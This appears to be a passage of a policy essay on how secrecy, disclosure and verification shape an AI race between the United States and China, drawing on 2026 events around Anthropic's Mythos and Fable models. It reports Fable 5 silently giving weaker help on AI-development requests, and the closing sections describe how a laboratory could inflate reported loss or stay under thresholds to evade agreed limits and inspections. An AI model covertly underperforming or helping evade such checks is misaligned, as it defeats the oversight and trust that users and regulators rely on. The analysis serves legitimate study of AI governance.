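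Drexler warns that what one culture considers acceptable strategic ambiguity can look like deception in another. His essay gives no example involving AI, but the danger is plausible. A government that mistakes deliberate vagueness for lying will probably distrust the other side's reassurances as well as its red line, and may conclude that its rival's aims are worse than it had feared. Drexler adds that generals, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians often read the same uncertainty differently, even within one government. Diplomats may therefore agree on what a vague statement means without changing how a defence ministry reads it.

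Kreps hopes that governments will be calmer once they can see each other's progress, but Drexler thinks uncertainty gives them a reason to cooperate, because none of them can be confident of winning an AI arms race. He fears that a government that saw it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. He would have states prove the limits of their weapons without revealing how they work.

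In the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests that either outcome depends on what leaders believe AGI would do for its owner. Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if they expected to copy the technology and use it better. A hidden American project would then give them a reason to spy but little reason to attack.

### Hiding the project or preparing for the worst

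Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative for a United States that refuses to limit its AI development under threat. The country would protect its AI projects and promise massive retaliation for sabotage. It would also deliberately keep enemies uncertain about how advanced those projects were, where to strike and how Washington would respond. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

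This strategy combines two kinds of vagueness that have opposite effects. In the example, hiding the project leads a maxmin watcher to attack, because it could lose 50 by waiting and only 40 by attacking. If the watcher is also unsure how the developer would retaliate, so that it could lose anything from 20 to 60 by attacking, it waits, because the worst loss from attacking is now larger than the worst loss from waiting. But if the developer hid its project so well that the watcher couldn't rule out a 70 per cent chance that it had passed the line, the watcher would attack again. The strategy therefore prevents an attack only while the watcher's worst possible loss from attacking exceeds its worst possible loss from waiting.

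Researchers at RAND have proposed making a rival's progress less frightening instead. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind and prepare its society to withstand harm from AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. If such preparations cut the watcher's possible loss from 100 to 70, its worst-case expected loss from waiting would be 35, less than the 40 from attacking. Even a maxmin watcher would then wait, despite having learned nothing new about the project.

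Resilience can also alarm a rival, depending on what a state protects. Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of American AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja would see confirmation of hostile intent in a heavily protected project whose owner refused inspections and negotiations. MAIM also needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. Protecting hospitals and power stations against AI-enabled attacks is less provocative, because it makes a country less afraid without making its AI projects harder for a rival to see or stop.

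## How rivals have responded to withheld AI models

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and declined to sell it to the public. Chinese officials could read about the model but couldn't try it, and by August they feared that someone would use it against China. This is closer than any earlier episode to a case where a rival has to guess at an AI capability that the leader is withholding. But China also faced a demonstrated American lead, a refusal of access, and export controls, any of which could explain its reaction.

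### What Anthropic revealed and what it withheld

Anthropic was fairly open about what the model could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The company also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first model card for a model it wasn't selling.

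Anthropic restricted access to the model, giving it only to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted to give defenders a head start in fixing flaws.

Everyone else had to take the results on trust. Online commenters wondered whether the announcement was hype and recalled that GPT-2, a much earlier model, had also been announced and then held back on safety grounds (InfoQ, 2026). A government that plans for the worst case would be less inclined to dismiss the claims. Like the investors in Ui's model, it would treat an alarming report of unknown quality as accurate.

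On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block or redirect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without those filters, and Amazon's cloud business announced that only existing Mythos Preview customers would get it (AWS, 2026). *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic still had not disclosed the parameter count, the architecture, or the training data and methods.

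Those details would have helped a competitor build a similar model but done little to calm a foreign government. A Chinese official would more likely have wanted to know whether American intelligence agencies were using Mythos, and for what. *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners but not the other organisations. The main doubt was therefore about intentions, and Anthropic could not have removed it alone because it can't speak for those agencies.

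### The export controls of June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

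The Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI models. It did not last long. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again and mentioned, without details, Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. In a statement quoted by Fox Business, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a review of "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

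For 18 days, American AI companies faced an unclear limit set by their own government. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The vagueness may have resulted from haste rather than strategy.

The ban alarmed American allies, among others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, published during the ban, cites a report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned other G7 leaders about the danger of relying on American models. China lost less because Anthropic already refused to serve it, but the ban showed Beijing that Washington would treat a commercial model as a strategic asset.

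### What Beijing did

*Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (InternetUA, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from early August that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. The officials were drafting responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies first, but were not preparing immediate action against American developers. They also wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this private worry with China's public campaign for open and cheap AI.

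A dispute over copying made matters worse. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model said to rival some of the best American ones. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened sanctions if developers found that their intellectual property had been stolen. China's commerce ministry said it would take "all necessary measures" in response. Neither side specified what it would do. There was little outward sign that Bessent's vagueness made Chinese companies more careful, and the two governments were still arguing in September. The Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) describes Beijing's reply to accusations of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another.

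China kept preparing for AI talks with the United States. At the end of August, it rebuked Anthropic and set terms for the dialogue, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, according to Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026), the talks had an agenda and a lead negotiator, and Washington reportedly planned to raise cyberattacks directed by AI.

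The most explicit official warning came on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator that named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Chen gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He also wrote that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "AI versus AI" (Alexander Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

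That phrase suggests how China might protect itself. If fixing old software is enough to defend its networks, American vagueness gives China a reason to do so. But if China needs a model as good as Mythos to find the flaws first, it would have to speed up its own AI development to defend itself.

Xi's visit went ahead in late September, which shows that Beijing still wanted to talk. The visit is not evidence that talking slowed either side's AI programme.

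None of these reported steps amounts to racing in the sense of giving up safety for speed. Officials complained, drafted sanctions and prepared for negotiations. Chinese companies didn't become more secretive either. Moonshot's July release and DeepSeek's September release of V4.1-Flash both came after the Mythos announcement. Spending is harder to interpret, because a larger Chinese AI budget after April could be a response to Mythos but could equally reflect growing demand or plans made the year before.

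### A DeepSeek researcher's reasons for racing

The same weekend that Chen's article appeared, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu explained on his personal blog why he kept working on AI that would soon do his job. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. His post spread widely in China, and Zhang (2026) translates much of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

Liu gave two reasons. One was that if he slowed down, other companies' models would still advance and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Ambiguity about the other companies' plans doesn't affect this argument, because racing looks better to him whatever they do.

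His other reason was that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI open and cheap, as he thought it should be. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. To someone who believes this, the worst possible outcome of holding back is very bad.

But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been clear about his aims. In Zhang's summary, he believes democracies should do everything possible to stay ahead in AI, which implies export controls against China. When she explained this to a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI, he found it almost too simple to be true. She writes that political analysts in Beijing tend to search the same statements for evidence of a coordinated plot against China.

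A clear statement of intentions can therefore fail to reassure readers, either because they disbelieve it or because they believe it and dislike what it promises. In the illustrative race, p was the chance that the leader seeks dominance. If the leader announced that it does, every estimate of p would rise, and even a rival that works with ordinary probabilities would then race.

Liu is one employee, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed his post nor asked him to remove it. The comments were overwhelmingly supportive, but people who comment on a viral post are not representative of Chinese researchers, let alone of the officials who set policy.

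Amodei's September essay probably reinforced the distrust. It called for slower AI development, but also for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's foreign ministry responded by urging cooperation and warning against fear-mongering and confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Beijing may see an American call for restraint that keeps China behind as a deal that favors the United States.

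### Vagueness or the lead itself?

Four features of American conduct could have caused the Chinese anxiety, and each should have left a somewhat different trace.

| Possible cause | What it would lead us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstrated lead | Officials point to what the models can do | Chen cited the models' capabilities |
| Denied access | Officials complain about being shut out | They asked why Anthropic refused ordinary use |
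| The June export order | Anxiety falls once the order ends | Reports described growing anxiety in August |
| Vagueness about capability | Anxiety falls once outsiders can test the model | Anxiety grew after Fable 5 went on sale, but its filters blocked hacking |

The first two causes fit the record best. Anthropic had described Mythos in great detail, and the published details seem to have frightened Chinese officials more than the missing ones did. A rival that knew exactly how good Mythos was at finding flaws would still have had reason to worry.

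The timing makes it less likely that the June order was the main cause, although the order might have left a lasting impression of American intentions. Older chip controls also remained in force, so general resentment of export controls could still plausibly be part of the explanation.

The test of vagueness in the last row is weak because Fable 5 let outsiders try most of what the new model could do, but not the hacking skills that worried Beijing. A better test would be for Anthropic to let a body that China trusts measure those skills while still refusing to sell the model. If the anxiety fell, doubt about capability was part of the problem; otherwise, the lead or the refusal of access would be more likely causes.

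Such a test would not remove doubt about how the model would be used. Chinese officials feared that someone would use Mythos against them, and a precise measurement of its abilities would not show who was using it. Ambiguity about American intentions is the kind most likely to have mattered in this case, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the denial of access, which officials seem to have taken as a clue to those intentions.

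### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic also tried concealment on its competitors. It disclosed in Fable 5's system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and safeguards, that the model would give less effective help to anyone trying to develop advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which gives examples such as building the systems for a model's initial training or designing AI chips. Users would see when a safeguard affected requests involving hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, but not when one affected requests involving AI development.

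The hidden limits applied to work on rival models in general. The safeguards against distillation were visible, though many accounts describe the hidden limits as a trap for people copying the model.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that the safeguard would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. That figure gives an AI developer little idea of its own risk. If all the affected requests came from people working on AI models, and their requests made up 1 per cent of traffic, 3 per cent of those requests would get a weakened answer. If their requests made up only 0.1 per cent of traffic, the share would rise to 30 per cent. A cautious engineer would have to plan for the higher figure and double-check every answer, including the many that Anthropic had not weakened.

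Anthropic was deliberately ambiguous. It announced the policy but hid each use of it, so a competitor could not learn where the line was by watching for refusals. Users who see a refusal can rephrase the request or use another tool, but they can lose weeks of work if the refusal is hidden.

Honest users faced the same doubt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers, not from the Chinese laboratories that the restrictions were meant to keep out. Within about two days Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, though it kept them in place. It apologised and said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

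Anthropic stopped hiding the limits because of its customers, before anyone could see how rivals would respond. If it had kept them hidden, the limits might have slowed competitors that relied on Fable 5, but they would also have given those competitors a reason to build or buy an alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise thinks friendly governments will not adopt a model that its developer can silently weaken.

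### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

In the autumn Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

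METR kept the right to report that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full would not have settled what it meant.

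A competitor that reads the assessment learns METR's conclusions but little of the best evidence for them. The gaps are obvious, and a competitor that plans for the worst might assume they hide a breakthrough. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a rival that believes it is far behind is less careful about safety.

Full disclosure could also have sped up the race by teaching competitors the methods. Anthropic had to choose between helping rivals directly and possibly frightening them, and it gave only the first danger as its reason. Which effect is larger probably depends on the competitor. One that could use the methods within weeks would gain a lot from reading them, while one without enough chips might gain little and still be frightened by what Anthropic withheld.

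Concealment can also make a developer's progress look less alarming than it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so a competitor that relied only on Anthropic's public account could have underestimated its progress. METR published both documents on 5 November, too recently for other companies to have visibly responded.

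### What Chinese developers leave out

Chinese companies reveal more than Anthropic does in one respect, since anyone can download and test many of their models. They can still be vague about how much computing power they have and what they haven't released. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outsiders could therefore judge how efficient that run was, but not how large the whole effort had been.

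That may have been ordinary accounting rather than an attempt to keep Washington uncertain. Some Chinese companies also have a legal reason to say little about their hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations says they can get advanced American-designed chips through "poorly guarded loopholes", and a company that does so would be unwise to disclose which chips it has.

Releasing a model openly also reveals nothing about the next one. Liu expected AI-written kernels to match his own within six months to a year. This hints at how quickly someone inside DeepSeek thought AI was improving, but it's only a personal forecast.

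American officials who face these gaps have the same problem as their Chinese counterparts. In the summer, Trump said he wanted to be careful with new controls on AI because he didn't want the United States to fall behind China. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the leading Chinese models were three to eight months behind. A president who relied on the middle of that range might feel free to slow down a little, unless he worried about unreleased Chinese models. Trump's remark could reflect either worst-case planning or a simple wish to stay ahead.

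### Other reasons to race, and other races

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing goals other than matching American models, because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. If fear of hidden American models were driving Chinese AI policy, matching those models should be the developers' main goal. A company that sells cheap models to factories has no obvious reason to change its plans when Anthropic withholds a better hacking tool.

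A weakness of this evidence is that a developer that cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier may look just like one that has chosen not to compete. If a chip shortage explains Chinese restraint, that restraint could end as soon as the chips arrive, whatever American companies disclose.

Money and competition at home explain much of the race among American companies. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI all backed a slowdown within about a day of each other. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks they see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong reason to keep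 racing.

The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is not quite right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped, so openness about plans would be useless. Companies that would slow down if they could trust each other are closer to the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game, where fear of a few determined aggressors spreads to everyone else. If Martin has described the companies' motives correctly, their secrecy could keep all of them racing. If the money matters more, secrecy probably makes little difference.

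### How to recognise worst-case reasoning

Chen may have been reasoning from the worst case when his article warned about attacks that nobody had reported, but a minister with a single, moderate estimate of the danger could have written the same article. His ministry's job is to prepare for attacks before they happen, and ministries that warn of threats tend to gain money and influence, as the US Air Force did from its high estimates of Soviet missiles.

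Better evidence would come from a government becoming more or less sure of its best guess without changing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme to secure Chinese power stations costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 40 if an AI-enabled attack came. The programme is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 12.5 per cent. An agency that acts on a best guess of 10 per cent would not buy it, but a maxmin agency that thinks the chance could be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent would. If inspections then narrowed the range to between 8 and 12 per cent, the best guess would still be 10 per cent, but the maxmin agency would cancel the programme.

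If a new demonstration of American hacking skill raised the best guess to 15 per cent, even an agency that ignored the worst case would buy the programme. Most of what happened in 2026 was of this kind, because Anthropic's announcements gave China new reasons for concern as well as new doubts.

Another sign of ambiguity aversion would be a government that believes warnings but discounts reassurances, as in Ui's model. Beijing does seem to have taken Anthropic's claims about Mythos seriously while distrusting its calls for restraint. However, Anthropic backed its claims with 244 pages of results, and made its calls for restraint in an essay that also asked for tighter limits on China, so a reader with no bias toward warnings might have reacted the same way.

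Internal planning documents would be the most convincing evidence. Memoranda that are now public show that McNamara's staff kept separate Soviet missile forecasts for the likely and the most pessimistic cases. An equivalent Chinese file would show the ministry's best estimate of what Mythos could do, the highest estimate it considered, and the estimate it used to set the budget.

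## Disclosure and verification as ways to narrow a rival's estimates

A leader can try to calm a pessimistic rival by disclosing information, which helps only if the rival believes it, or by accepting verification, which lets the rival check for itself. Governments have decades of experience with both from nuclear arms control. AI developers have much less, although OpenAI and Anthropic each published rare internal measurements of their models' progress in late 2026.

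### What each tool can tell a rival

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count those chips much as they once counted missiles. The chips could also produce signed records of their work, a technique called hardware attestation. Outside evaluators can test the finished model.

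| Tool | What the rival learns | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | Which runs the developer admits to | Whether there are others |
| Chip counts | The most computing the developer could do at known sites | What the chips are doing, and whether more are hidden |
| Data-centre monitoring | When a site is busy, and roughly with what kind of work | How good the resulting model is |
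| Hardware attestation | That certain chips ran the declared program | What all the other chips ran |
| Outside tests | What one model could do when tested | What it could do with more training, and what other models exist |

Everything in the table concerns capability. Inspecting a data centre can't show whether its owner wants to dominate anyone, but a leader can sometimes turn an intention into a promise about something visible. For example, a rival might be able to check the promise "we will not train a model above this size before 2028", but not "we will not use our AI against you". The foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest propose need this kind of checking, because removing a dangerous option reassures a rival only if it can confirm the option is gone.

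### A declared training run, step by step

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. It would give each government warning of what the other was building, but would let both keep building. It would work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a threshold of computing power. They ban any training run above it on the chips the agreement covers, unless the developer declares the run in advance and accepts monitoring.
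2. National laws require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces.
3. A secretariat that both countries govern receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
4. If something doesn't match, the secretariat asks for controlled access to the site.
5. The governments have already agreed on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

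The secretariat would still not know about chips missing from the inventories, and it would need help from other countries that host chips or cloud services. It would learn how much computing went into a model, but not what the model could do or who would use it. A developer could also stay just under the threshold.

As algorithms improve and need less computing power, a developer could also build, without telling anyone, a system that it would once have had to declare. A METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

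Daley argues that such a deal makes sense only if both governments expect that AI development will continue, that a small lead won't become a lasting monopoly, and that being surprised would harm them more than secrecy would help them. A government that thinks its lead will be decisive has no reason to give warning, and Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

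Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states do share an interest in holding back from superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that everyone hold back and races only because it expects others to race. In that case verification could remove the reason for racing, which it could not do in a prisoner's dilemma. They also expect verification to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and train new ones on the same kind of chips that run the models they sell.

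### How well could inspectors do this now?

A verification system has to confirm that declared computing was what the developer said it was and that no undeclared computing took place. The second task is harder because it means ruling out undeclared computing across a whole country.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* focuses on the first job and describes equipment that engineers could add to existing AI hardware. Confidential data would never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form, and the system would release only information that both sides had agreed on beforehand. The system has not been built, and the author invites readers to look for weaknesses in the design before anyone builds it.

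One reader asked Naci, the design's author, whether it would rule out training a model across several data centres, since data sent between sites might secretly go to unmonitored chips. As a possible fix, the same reader suggested monitoring every site involved and checking that whatever left one arrived at another. Another reader worried about false alarms. If a system makes 1,000 checks a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, and a real violation happens once every five years, inspectors will see about 50 false alarms for each real violation. A government that plans for the worst may treat all 50 as cheating.

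Missed violations matter just as much, and so does uncertainty about how many inspectors miss. As an invented example, suppose a rival puts the chance that a developer is hiding a forbidden run at between 10 and 70 per cent, and inspectors then report that they found nothing. If everyone knows that inspectors miss one violation in five, the rival's highest estimate falls from 70 to about 32 per cent. If they might miss as many as four in five, the highest estimate that a maxmin rival has to allow for falls only to about 65 per cent. Ui found the same difficulty with good news from a source of unknown quality.

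Publishing the failures of verification equipment is valuable. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, which fits monitoring equipment to racks of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the bad ones. A system with a published miss rate of one in five could reassure a rival more than an untested one that its makers call excellent.

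*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses possible agreements using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political obstacles. This is sensible because suspicious governments will make the same assumptions when deciding whether to sign.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that other disagreements remained and that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries kept testing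 underground for more than 25 years.

Invented numbers can illustrate the dispute between the two sides. Suppose the instruments record 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits would find the test 35 per cent of the time, and three would find it 15 per cent of the time. If better instruments could rule out all but eight tremors, three visits would find the test 37.5 per cent of the time. Better instruments could therefore have raised American confidence more than four extra inspections, without letting more Americans into the Soviet Union.

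Moscow objected that inspectors could also be spies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but the same openness can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. If no level of access can reassure one side without endangering the other, they won't reach a deal, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons. One of their cases is Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, where inspections risked exposing the agency that protected Saddam from coups.

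Ambiguity-averse governments have the most to gain from verification but may be the least able to agree on it, because planning for the worst raises the number of inspections the rival demands and lowers the number the host will accept. Suppose each inspection has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the rival will sign only if a year of inspections has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching one. Each inspection also has a 2 to 6 per cent chance of exposing a serious weakness, and the host will accept a total risk of no more than 25 per cent. If both governments use the midpoints, the rival needs at least six inspections and the host will accept up to seven, so they can agree. If both plan for the worst, the rival needs at least nine and the host will accept no more than four, so they cannot.

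Daley fears that AI will make the trade-off worse. Better software can extract more evidence of cheating from the same records, but also more about everything else, such as how a laboratory trains its models. The host then restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better instruments reduced the need for visits in the seismic example, but better AI analysis might also make each visit more dangerous to the host.

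### When New START's inspections stopped

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

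The three years between the suspension and the expiry are the most useful period for this question, because the limits remained in place without inspections. Each side could still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not to see how many warheads were on each missile, which inspectors had been able to check.

American officials became less sure about Russia's forces, but their best guess barely changed. The State Department could no longer certify that Russia was complying, but it judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023 and might have exceeded it slightly during part of 2024. This comes close to testing whether uncertainty alone leads to worst-case reasoning, which the Mythos case could not test because new reasons for concern arrived along with new doubts.

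The United States did not respond by deploying more warheads while the treaty lasted, but it did begin to consider it. In October 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing to load more warheads onto existing missiles, and in June 2024 a White House official said that the country might need a larger deployed force within a few years. The commission and the official were both worried about China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's, and China had never been part of the treaty, so the loss of inspections was probably a minor reason for the change.

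Russian planning is harder to see from outside. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington let the treaty expire without formally accepting, and Donald Trump called for a new and better one. The expiry ended both the legal limits and the remaining hope of inspections, so observers could not tell from a build-up after February 2026 which of the two losses had caused it.

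Both countries could wait because they had spare warheads in storage and room for them on their missiles. If one had caught the other cheating, it could have responded within months or a few years. A government that discovered its rival was far ahead in AI would have no similar reserve of better models to deploy, so losing sight of an AI programme could be more alarming than losing sight of a few hundred warheads.

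### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published a measurement that AI companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

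*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, or log-perplexity. Researchers give the model text it has not seen, split into short pieces called tokens, and record the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. If a model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to three tokens, its loss would be about 0.71.

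Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, which means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about one half. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

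Using data on 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A competitor that had watched only OpenAI's public releases would have struggled to work this out.

But the figures show competitors where OpenAI is now without establishing how fast it is moving, so they still allow very different readings. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research all at once. A competitor that believes this might expect progress to slow again, while one that plans for the worst would assume the rapid pace continues into 2027.

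Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who judged OpenAI by loss alone would have thought it was making little progress while its products improved greatly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

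Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company used its own data and units. They can tell that both companies are improving but not who is ahead, which is what a worried competitor would most like to know.

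Still, one company took a risk by disclosing, and another responded with its own disclosure. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what a Chinese laboratory would do, because both companies are American and their leaders had just called for a slowdown.

### Can a laboratory game the measure?

Some differences between laboratories are innocent. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.83 and 0.67, and only the second would seem to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly agreed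 that some adjustment of this kind was easy.

Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. A company facing a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, cut every reported probability by a tenth and assign the difference to nonsense tokens. The model's ranking of the sensible tokens would not change, and anyone who knew the trick could reverse it. But the reported loss would rise by about 0.105, which would hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, or almost five years at its earlier one.

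Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a company could easily raise its model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be trivial, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

A limit based on an honest measurement could still have bad effects. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also find better training methods while the limit was in force, as Lorica notes, and then jump ahead when it rose.

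OpenAI has disclosed these figures, but for now nobody outside the company can verify them by repeating the measurement, because the test text comes from its private code. Rivals that trust OpenAI have still learned something from the figures, but the rest have learned mainly what OpenAI wants people to believe.

### When openness backfires

If the truth lies within a maxmin rival's range, an accurate disclosure that the rival believes can't make its worst estimate any worse, because the disclosure only removes possibilities. But a rival that relies on a single best guess will be more afraid if the truth turns out to be worse than it thought.

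However, that holds only if the rival had already imagined something at least as bad. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model well ahead of anything on sale. Readers who had feared a much larger gap could relax a little, but the chart gave a new worry to those who had never considered one. Anthropic's account of Mythos probably gave some Chinese officials a new worry too.

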